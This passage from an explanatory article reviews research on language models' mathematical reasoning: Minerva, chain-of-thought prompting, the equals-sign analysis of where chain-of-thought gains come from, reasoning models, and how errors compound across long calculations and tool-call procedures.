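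The word "alone" left open what a model of the same size could do with different training or a different way of answering. In June 2022, Google researchers addressed this in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). They created Minerva by further training the existing PaLM models on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Ordinary cleaning of web text often destroys formulas, so they took care to keep them intact. Minerva wrote out its working before answering, and in some tests it solved each problem many times and gave the most common final answer. This voting helps because a problem has many possible wrong answers, so mistaken attempts are less likely to agree.

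The clearest gains came on MATH, a set of 12,000 school and competition problems without answer options. PaLM with 540 billion parameters solved 8.8%, while Minerva of the same size solved 33.6% with one attempt per problem and 50.3% with voting. Even the 8-billion-parameter Minerva solved 14.1%, more than the PaLM model over sixty times its size, so the training text mattered more than the number of parameters for these problems.

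On the STEM part of MMLU, by contrast, the small Minerva scored 35.6%, far below the large PaLM's 58.7% in the same study. One would expect this if many STEM questions depend on facts, which larger models retain better. The large Minerva scored 63.9% with one attempt and 75.0% with voting, so most of its gain over PaLM came from voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues had changed several things at once, so these totals do not separate the effect of mathematical text from that of written working.

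Progress was faster than professional forecasters had expected. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of MMLU, organised a contest in which they predicted the best scores for the end of June 2022. As he reports in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), they expected 57.1% on MMLU, but the best score was about 68%. On MATH, where the best score at the time of the contest was 6.9%, they expected 12.7%. Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH was published on 30 June 2022, the 

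date the forecasts were for.

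## Chain-of-thought prompting and questions that contain an equals sign

Minerva combined new training text with written working. An earlier Google paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), had tested written working by itself, without further training. It changed only the solved examples that came before each question. In standard prompting, each example gave a question and its answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, each example also included the working, and the model answered the new question in the same style.

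In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in its prompt gave only final answers. When the examples also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

Writing out the working helps because a model produces each new token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which are successive stages of calculation. Llama-3 8B, a small open model, has 32. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, traced this process in simple addition problems. Signs of the right operation appeared around layers 13 and 14, the numbers followed in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at about layer 18. A model that answers the apple problem directly has to do a subtraction and an addition in one pass through the layers.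 If it first writes "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 becomes part of the text, and the model only has to add 6.

A longer reply also means more passes through the model's layers, which might help regardless of what the extra text says. To test this, Wei and colleagues had LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, write a row of dots before its answer. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. LaMDA scored 6.4% with the dots, 6.5% with no working and 14.3% with a chain of thought. Writing the chain of thought after the answer didn't help (6.1%). Writing only an equation didn't help either (5.4%), apparently because LaMDA could not turn a whole word problem into one equation. On MAWPS, an easier set, an equation raised the score from 43.2% to 50.1%, and a chain of thought raised it to 57.9%.

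### Gains by model size and number of steps

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models on five sets of word problems. In four of the sets the model has to write the number itself, while the fifth, AQuA, contains algebra problems with five answer options. Each prompt had eight solved examples, or four for AQuA. The GPT-3 models in the table are later versions than the one Hendrycks and colleagues tested. Codex is an OpenAI model trained on program code.

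| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain of thought | AQuA, direct | AQuA, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% | 18.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | 15.4% | 13.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | 24.8% | 35.8% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | 25.5% | 20.6% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | 25.6% | 22.4% |
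| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | 25.2% | 35.8% |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% | 29.5% | 45.3% |

Most of the models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse when they wrote out their working. Their steps were fluent but illogical, and they often gave no answer that a program could extract. That is probably why the smallest GPT-3 model scored 8.7% on AQuA, where guessing gives 20%.

The gains on AQuA were much smaller than on GSM8K, and two fairly large models scored lower with chain-of-thought prompting. Guessing explains little of the difference. The chance correction raises the largest PaLM's gain on AQuA only from 11 points to 13 (from 6.5% to about 20%), compared with 39 on GSM8K. AQuA's algebra was harder for these models. Answer options do make the working harder to judge, because, as Wei and colleagues note, a model is much more likely to reach the right option through wrong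 reasoning than to write the right number that way.

MAWPS has separate subsets for one-step and multi-step problems, so the two can be compared directly. When answering directly, the largest PaLM got 94.1% of the one-step problems right but only 42.2% of the multi-step ones, a gap of 52 points. With a chain of thought, it got 94.1% and 94.7%. The largest GPT-3 went from 90.9% to 88.8% on one-step problems and from 33.8% to 91.7% on multi-step ones. The gap also disappeared for Codex, while LaMDA's shrank from 66 points to 31. So for the three strongest models, nearly all of the difficulty of these multi-step problems came from having to answer without written working. However, the problems are short, and later experiments with longer calculations found that errors build up even in written working.

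### Which tasks gain

The success on word problems led people to use chain of thought for almost everything. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether this was justified. From 4,642 papers at three 2024 conferences, they kept the 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers on the same model and dataset, which gave them 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a short program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.1% without chain of thought and 56.8% with it.

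Researchers are presumably more likely to publish a comparison when chain of thought works, which makes the large averages somewhat less trustworthy but the small one more convincing.

Some of the exceptions also involved symbolic steps. One was Moral Scenarios, the MMLU subject whose options pair verdicts on two separate actions. A model that writes down its verdicts one at a time can then look for the matching pair, so the gain from chain-of-thought prompting fits the suspicion that GPT-3 scored low partly because of the format.

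Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests of 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama, on 20 datasets, asking for either step-by-step reasoning or an immediate answer. Chain of thought raised average accuracy from 22.6% to 50.2% on mathematics and from 45.2% to 56.1% on symbolic tasks. It added 4.2 points on tests of knowledge, 2.0 on what they call soft reasoning (for example, law-school admission questions and murder mysteries) and 0.9 on common sense. The mathematical average would have risen further without GPQA, on which every model stayed near the 25% expected from guessing, with or without chain of thought.

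Small gains like these could be due to chance, so Sprague and colleagues applied a paired bootstrap to the 13 datasets on knowledge, soft reasoning and common sense. They had two results from the same model for each question, one with chain of thought and one without. A bootstrap draws questions at random from the dataset, putting each one back, until it has as many as the original. Some questions therefore appear several times and others not at all. The gain is then calculated on this new set. After thousands of these sets, the p-value is the proportion in which chain of thought gives no gain. The test is paired because the two results for a question always stay together, as in McNemar's test.

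Testing 14 models on 13 datasets gave 182 comparisons, so the Bonferroni correction lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/182, or about 0.00027. A comparison passed only if chain of thought fell short in at most about one draw in 3,600. Fifty-nine passed, including 26 of the 28 on MMLU or MMLU-Pro. Both are usually classed as tests of knowledge, so the consistent gains on them needed explaining.

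### Splitting MMLU by the equals sign

Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that would predict when chain of thought turns a wrong direct answer into a right one. They trained a simple classifier, a program that learns which words go with an outcome, on the questions and the models' written working. Checking only for an equals sign worked as well as using the whole classifier. They therefore divided each test into questions where "=" appeared in the question or the model's reply, and questions where it appeared in neither.

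If s is the proportion of questions with "=", the gain on the whole test is

total gain = s × (gain on "=" questions) + (1 − s) × (gain on the others)

The table gives the two terms of this sum for some of the models.

| Test and model | Questions with "=" | Total gain (points) | From "=" questions | From the others | "=" share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 7B | 10.9% | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 9.8% |
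| MMLU, GPT-4o | 10.3% | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 57.6% |
| MMLU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 72.1% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B | 10.6% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 94.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, Mistral 7B | 41.8% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 50.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 44.1% | 17.7 | 17.1 | 0.6 | 96.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4% | 16.2 | 14.8 | 1.3 | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 70B | 39.6% | 11.4 | 11.1 | 0.3 | 97.6% |

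Dividing each term by its proportion of questions gives the change in accuracy within that group. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU by about 23 points on "=" questions (2.4/0.103) and by 2 points on the others. On MMLU-Pro, the gains were 39 points and 1 point, respectively.

The best-known figure from this analysis is that "=" questions account for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU. Across the 14 models, the share ranges from 9.8% to 100%, with a median of about 62%, and for eight of them more than a third of the gain came from questions without an equals sign. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) cites the figure as 95%, without the "as much as". On MMLU-Pro the gain is more consistently concentrated in "=" questions, with a median share of 89%. This is partly because the share of a gain, like the share of errors, depends on the mix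 of questions, and "=" questions are about four times as common there.

### A concentrated gain can leave a gap

Even a share of 95% does not show whether models still do worse on calculation questions. In the invented example below, a test has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them contain an equals sign.

| | With "=" (200 questions) | Without "=" (800 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right when answering directly | 100 (50%) | 680 (85%) |
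| Right with chain of thought | 157 (78.5%) | 683 (85.4%) |
| Extra right answers | 57 | 3 |

Questions with an equals sign account for 57 of the 60 extra right answers, or 95%. Accuracy on them is still lower than on the other questions, although the error gap has shrunk from 35 points to about 7. If their accuracy had started at 70% instead of 50%, the same 57 answers would have raised it to 98.5%, well above that of the other questions, and their share of the gain would still have been 95%.

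Sprague and colleagues published the gains of the two groups but not their accuracies, so the gap in accuracy is unknown, though scores for a few subjects give a hint. Answering directly, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.8% in Elementary Mathematics and 39.6% in High School Mathematics, against 67.5% on MMLU as a whole. With chain of thought, it scored 88.4% and 71.5%, against 72.6% overall. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 61.5% to 82.2% in High School Mathematics, against 85.0% overall. So with chain of thought, elementary mathematics was easier than the average subject for the smaller Llama, and high-school mathematics was about as easy. Gopher, with 35 times as many parameters as the smaller Llama, had scored 23.7% in High School Mathematics. But Sprague and colleagues listed these subjects because they had improved the most, so scores in other mathematical subjects were probably lower.

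### What the equals sign misses

The rule catches calculations that reading only the question would miss, because it also searches the model's reply. The invented dosage question in the first section (70 kg, 5 mg per kg, every eight hours) contains no equals sign, but a model would very likely write "70 × 5 = 350" while answering it.

It also means that a question's type depends on the model's response. The proportion of MMLU-Pro questions in the "=" group ranges from 35.2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 44.1% for GPT-4o, although both took the same test. If a model answers a calculation question in a few sentences without calculating, the question counts as non-mathematical, and any error lowers the score of that group instead. This makes chain-of-thought prompting look more effective on calculation questions than it is. The rule can also misclassify questions in the other direction, since one that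 quotes a pH value with an equals sign but needs no calculation counts as mathematical.

Unfinished replies cause a related problem. The split leaves out questions on which the model gave no final answer, and 13.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's chain-of-thought replies on MMLU-Pro had none. The model's gain from chain-of-thought prompting is 12.4 points in the split but 6.8 in the overall scores, which seem to count those replies as wrong. If long calculations are more likely to be cut off before the final answer, leaving them out inflates the gain for the "=" group in particular.

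A tester could avoid most of these difficulties by labelling the questions before the test, either by hand or from a worked solution that the tested model did not write. The groups would then be the same for every model. Better labels would be unlikely to remove the difference between GPT-4o's gains of 39 points and 1 point on MMLU-Pro, because it is so large, but they could easily change a share of 60% or 70%.

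### Planning and execution

Solving a word problem involves planning (deciding which operations to use) and execution (carrying them out). Sprague and colleagues separated the two by asking models to write their plan as a short Python program. For the apple problem, the program would start with 23, subtract 20 and add 6. The model then either gave the answer at once or worked through the program step by step. In another condition, a Python interpreter ran the program instead.

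The experiments used GSM8K and GSM8K-Hard, which contains the same questions but with much larger numbers. The table gives the accuracy of two of the four models.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K-Hard | GPT-4o Mini, GSM8K | GPT-4o Mini, GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1% | 12.8% | 32.8% | 12.3% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 39.3% | 17.4% |
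| Plan, then chain of thought | 94.7% | 49.7% | 92.0% | 51.5% |
| Chain of thought only | 96.1% | 47.8% | 94.2% | 52.2% |
| Plan, then Python | 94.4% | 68.0% | 90.5% | 70.4% |

Llama's score on GSM8K rose by only 3 points when it wrote a plan and then answered at once, compared with 56 points when it worked through the same kind of plan. The models could mostly work out what to calculate, but direct answers failed because they could not do the calculation in one go. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought mainly improves execution.

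They also describe chain of thought as a poor substitute for a proper calculating tool. This is clearly true on GSM8K-Hard, where Python beat chain of thought by about 20 points for both models. On ordinary GSM8K, Python was slightly worse than chain of thought for three of the four models, because the numbers are small and there were few arithmetic mistakes to prevent. Larger numbers also lowered Llama's score with Python, from 94.4% to 68.0%. Python handles large numbers exactly, so this drop must come from faulty programs or from problems that no longer make sense with the new numbers.

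On logic problems, the results depend on whether the model can translate the problem into a form that a tool accepts. On a set of simple deductions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.5% with chain of thought and 91.7% with an automatic theorem prover. On FOLIO, whose logic problems are in more natural language, the prover could not process 16.7% of the translations, and the model scored 70.0% with the prover, slightly below its 72.4% with chain of thought.

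Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about execution with a different design. They tested the two halves of each problem separately. For someone who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, a model had to write the expression 12 × (50/60) in one test, and in the other it was given this expression and had to calculate its value. Averaged over four models, chain of thought added 58.7 points on calculating the value and 17.6 on writing the expression. When letters replaced the numbers, it added only 6.7 points on writing the expression. Llama-3 8B wrote the correct expression with letters for only 45.7% of the problems.

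Execution is the main obstacle when a model answers directly, but once it writes out its steps, misreading the problem matters more, as long as the numbers are small. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had a program recalculate every equation in PaLM's written working. Its score on GSM8K rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so arithmetic slips can't have been the main cause of the errors that remained after it wrote out its steps. They also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong written solutions and found that 54% had serious faults in understanding or coherence, while 46% were nearly right apart from something like a miscalculation or a missing step.

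A low score on numerical questions in a test that requires direct answers, such as the original MMLU, is weak evidence that a model does not know which calculation to do.

### After reasoning models

With a chain of thought, the best models that Sprague and colleagues tested already solved nearly all GSM8K problems. GPT-4o scored 95.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.1%. On the harder MATH problems, they scored 73.3% and 63.8%, respectively.

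Reasoning models write out their working anyway, so asking them to think step by step changes little. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports only marginal gains from doing so. The models performed significantly worse when given solved examples of the kind Wei and colleagues used.

Writing out the working still helps a great deal. Some models have a reasoning mode that users can turn off, so its effect can be measured with everything else held constant. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), turning it on raised Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro from 60.1% to 74.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 59.0% to 77.1%. Without it, the larger model did no better than the smaller one.

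Such comparisons are becoming difficult because many models write out their working even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that nothing prevented this in 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined. They therefore measured direct answers in two ways. They either asked for the final answer alone, or wrote the start of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

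Their most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition problems with numerical answers, chain of thought raised its score by 2.7 points compared with asking for only the answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to give only the answer. When asked for only the answer, it still wrote a longer reply to 79% of the problems. The wider set of open models wrote more of these longer replies on harder questions. Comparing chain of thought with an ordinary request for a direct answer will therefore tend to understate the gain most on questions that need working.

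Sprague and colleagues checked whether models were writing out calculations before answering by measuring where in each reply the answer began. In their direct-answer tests on MMLU, it began after 18 to 20 characters on average. That leaves no room for a calculation, so hidden calculations do not explain the contrast between the two groups of questions.

No one seems to have repeated the equals-sign split on reasoning models. The closest later studies used ordinary models. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found much smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting on commonsense questions than on symbolic problems such as AQuA's. Kurtulush tested three models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with direct answers limited to 32 tokens on most tests. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of about 61 points on both GSM8K and MATH, but by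 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC, a set of school science questions. The MMLU figure comes from 800 questions taken in order from the test file, so it may not represent all 57 subjects. Kurtulush also treated MMLU as a single type of task with few sequential steps, whereas Sprague and colleagues had found large differences within it.

Models trained to reason may show a different pattern. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on mathematics, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The trained model also improved on other kinds of reasoning, and it beat the original model on nearly all the tests that require no reasoning. Training on worked solutions to the same problems often lowered those other scores. If the benefits of reasoning training spread this widely, a smaller share of the gain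 might come from questions with an equals sign.

Repeating the study would require a new way to sort the questions, because reasoning models write so much that an equals sign could appear in the working for almost any question, including one that needs only a remembered fact. It would also require forcing the models to answer directly, since according to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer switch off reasoning in the current flagship models of three leading developers.

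## Controlled tests of longer calculations: why more steps bring more errors

The best models of 2024 solved nearly all the word problems in GSM8K, which take two to eight steps, when they used a chain of thought. Researchers study longer calculations with artificial tasks in which they can set the number of steps and know the correct result of each step.

The simplest reason longer calculations fail more often is that each step adds another chance of error. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. A model that is 99% accurate per step would complete 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time, compared with about 95% for one that is 99.9% accurate.

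A model whose calculation has gone wrong can still pick the right letter in a multiple-choice test. If it guesses blindly among four options whenever its calculation fails, its overall chance of a right answer is p^n + (1 − p^n)/4, which raises the 61% to about 70%.

| Steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99% per step, four options | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |
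| 5 | 77% | 95% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 93% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 70% | 95% |
| 95 | 0.8% | 38% | 54% | 91% |
| 196 | 0.004% | 14% | 35% | 82% |

Guessing may help less in real exams, because examiners often base the wrong options on common mistakes, so a faulty calculation can produce one of them. It may also help more, because a result that matches none of the options can prompt the model to recalculate.

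The formula also implies that a model can manage ln(s)/ln(p) steps at a chosen success rate s. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. This 0.9-point improvement would be hard to notice on a test of one-step questions, but it lets the model manage calculations ten times as long.

The formula p^n, where p is the accuracy per step and n is the number of steps, assumes that the steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^n only as a baseline, because recovery and dependence can push the true success rate well above or below it. Uneven difficulty can also make the formula inaccurate. If a model always gets 49 of 50 steps right and the remaining one right half the time, its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it completes the calculation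 50% of the time instead of the 61% given by 0.99^50.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any mistake is one of execution. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn of the conversation, the model receives one or more words, adds their values to a running total and reports the new total. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the total is 57. The next two words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring it to −39.

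The tests covered seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model received one word per turn and could not write out its working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, and this rate is clearly lower than the model's accuracy on the first turn.

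The models were also nearly perfect at looking up values or adding two numbers when they didn't have to keep a running total. When they received the numbers directly and had to add them to a running total, accuracy declined slowly over the turns, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The errors therefore came mainly from having to keep a result up to date while doing something else.

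Sinha and colleagues scored each turn against the model's own previous total. If the total is wrongly 60 and the model adds 5 to reach 65, that turn counts as correct. Carrying over an old mistake therefore doesn't by itself lower the score of later turns. Accuracy per turn still fell over the conversation, so the model was making new mistakes more often, and the p^n formula does not allow for that increase.

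### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes it contains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding system based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This pattern alone doesn't show that earlier mistakes cause later ones, because the first edit and later edits are both more likely to fail on difficult tasks.

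To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, most of the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length has an effect of its own. Accuracy fell further as the proportion of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A possible explanation is that a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

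Much larger non-reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also separated the effects of earlier errors and length, in long written answers. Changing the proportion of correct statements in the earlier text changed the accuracy of what followed, and accuracy fell with length even when that proportion stayed the same.

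Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, examined a simpler kind of error, a wrong value that the model keeps using. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, processed 400 records, numbering each one, and made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each later record, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. Irrelevant text before each record also made the count fail in every run. A model can do every later step correctly and still finish with a wrong answer because it never checks the number it started from.

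Reasoning models behaved differently in the running-total task. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when all earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. Their experiment doesn't show which matters more.

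Simpler remedies had mixed results. Prompting Gemma 3 models to write a chain of thought did not remove self-conditioning, but Sinha and colleagues consider that test hard to interpret because the reasoning they inserted could contain many kinds of error. Telling models to recheck the total on every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the longer replies soon filled the context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better, but this is possible only when the latest total is all the model needs.

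Reasoning may not protect a model from every kind of misleading context. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong answer to the same question earlier in the conversation. Performance on 43 numerical problems about shapes fell by 38% in tests of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last of which could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. In smaller models, performance generally fell further as the same mistake appeared more times. These results do not contradict the finding about the Qwen3 models, because repeating a wrong answer to one question is different from making a new mistake in a later step.

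Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models longer and longer lists of words and recorded the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about 99.99% accuracy per step. Adding a list is unusually forgiving, since a model can add the numbers in any order. Sinha and colleagues therefore also tested products of small matrices, where the order matters. Without written working, models could not multiply even two matrices, and they again did much better with it.

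### Fifteen models and procedures of up to 95 steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used procedures made up of basic arithmetic. Some use only one of the four operations throughout, while others pick an operation at random for each step. Each procedure starts from two numbers, and every step combines two earlier values. One of the shorter examples starts with S1 = 8 and S2 = 7:

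- S3 = S1 + S2 = 15
- S4 = S3 − S2 = 8
- S5 = S4 − S2 = 1
- S6 = S4 − S2 = 1
- S7 = S2 + S5 = 8

The answer is the last value, 8. The test has 55,000 such procedures, with 5 to 95 steps. Panda and colleagues ran it on 15 openly available models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95.

This decline is much slower than compounding would suggest. An accuracy of 63% on five steps corresponds to about 91% per step, and at that rate a model would complete 95 steps about once in 6,000 attempts. The decline is probably slower because the average mixes very different cases. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 60.0% overall, and the worst, Mistral-7B, scored 1.5%. Accuracy was also about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. If half of the cases had an accuracy of 99% per step and the other half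 79%, the average would be 63% at 5 steps and 19% at 95, where nearly all the successes would come from the easier half. An average over many models or question types therefore can't be used to work out the accuracy of a single step.

Part of the decline came from replies in which the scoring program could find no answer, rather than from arithmetic errors. These replies made up 28.8% of wrong answers at 5 steps and 43.1% at 95, or about 11% and 34% of all replies. Without them, accuracy still fell from about 71% at 5 steps to 31% at 95. The prompt may have caused some of the missing answers, because it included instructions both to give all the intermediate steps and to output only the final answer.

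The program scored the first answer in each reply, which matters when a model answers before it calculates. On the procedure above, Mistral-7B first gave 12 as its answer, then worked through all the steps correctly and got 8, but ended by repeating 12.

To find where calculations went wrong, Panda and colleagues checked every intermediate value a model wrote. They recalculated each step from the model's own earlier values, so one wrong value did not make all later steps count as wrong. The check covered ten models that showed their steps in at least half of their replies. On average, these models completed 88.8% of a 5-step procedure before the first error, but only 28.4% of a 95-step one.

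Arithmetic slips were the most common first error. State-tracking errors, in which a model used the wrong earlier value, swapped two values or skipped a step, rose from 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest. Because these are shares of first errors, arithmetic slips did not necessarily become rarer. Using the wrong value accounted for 14.8% of first errors when a step could use only the latest result and the second starting number, and for 22% to 26% when it could also use older results.

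Very large numbers explain some of the difficulty, since repeated multiplication soon produces them. But even when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% on procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% on those of 85 to 95 steps.

For seven of the ten models, between 12% and 20% of all examples had a correct final answer despite a wrong step. A mistake in S6 above, for example, would be harmless because S7 does not use it. Many other "wrong" steps were only slightly off. When Panda and colleagues raised the allowed difference from 0.1% to 1%, Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, completed 85.1% of a procedure before its first error, up from 51.7%.

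The strongest models had little trouble with long procedures when the arithmetic was easy. When the starting numbers were between 0 and 1 and each step could refer only to the latest result and the second starting number, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 96.8% of the addition and mixed procedures correctly. It scored 56.6% across all settings. Panda and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models.

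Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, found a similar contrast in tests of 53 models on 14 tasks such as adding, sorting and averaging. Some Qwen2.5 models scored above 95% on GSM8K but below 75% on these tasks. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on memorised shortcuts. Compounding errors could explain much of the gap, because many of the tasks are long. The lists have up to 64 numbers, and a model that gets 99.5% of additions right would add up 64 numbers correctly only 73% of the time. Giving GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier reasoning models more reasoning effort did not improve their accuracy on these tasks.

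### Carrying numbers through 196 tool calls

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on a longer procedure. Pai and Xian had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard algorithm that turns any text into a fixed-length code. For a short text, MD5 takes 64 rounds, which in their set-up required 196 calls to small programs called tools. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order and pass four large numbers from each round to the next. A single wrong digit would make the final code wrong.

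On one provider's servers, 21 (62%) of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right. Another 71 runs produced no code, many because the model stopped early or got stuck in a loop, and some because they were development runs that Pai and Xian had cut short. The success rate is therefore between 20% (21 of 105) and 62%. Even 20% is higher than the 14% expected if errors compound at 99% accuracy per call.

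Pai and Xian conclude that there is no fundamental barrier to long procedures. Their result is still compatible with compounding errors. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 99.75% per call would also give 62%, and 99.2% would give the lower estimate of 20%. The model could reach such accuracy partly because it had no arithmetic to do.

In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools. It did each calculation three times and returned the majority result, which removed most of its arithmetic errors. Full runs still failed, overwhelmingly because the first copy passed on a wrong number or skipped a step. Those runs still failed after every arithmetic error was corrected.

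When the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, runs usually collapsed within 12 to 24 calls. But in the running-total task, deleting earlier reasoning may have helped, so whether it is better to keep it seems to depend on the task.

The errors were not independent either. Seven of the longer runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of the successful runs did. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found the same kind of clustering in puzzles whose prompts supplied the solution method. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, where the player moves disks between pegs, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces change places, it made almost no errors on most steps but failed more than half the time on a few.

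Voting had helped Minerva on competition mathematics, but it works badly when a model's most common answer to a step is wrong, because asking more times makes that wrong answer more likely to win. Having the model predict several steps ahead helped more, apparently because a wrong move then led to visible contradictions. The hard steps also differed between models, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

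### Arithmetic inside the model

The tests so far treat one addition or multiplication as a single step, but a model can also fail within that step, partly because of how it splits numbers into tokens. Some model families, including Qwen and the early Llama models, split every number into single digits. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

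According to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left. It splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 into 890 and 12. To add the two numbers, it has to combine digits at different positions within their tokens, and the place value of each token depends on how many digits follow. When the numbers are written with commas, as 1,234,567 and 89,012, the groups line up, with 567 above 012.

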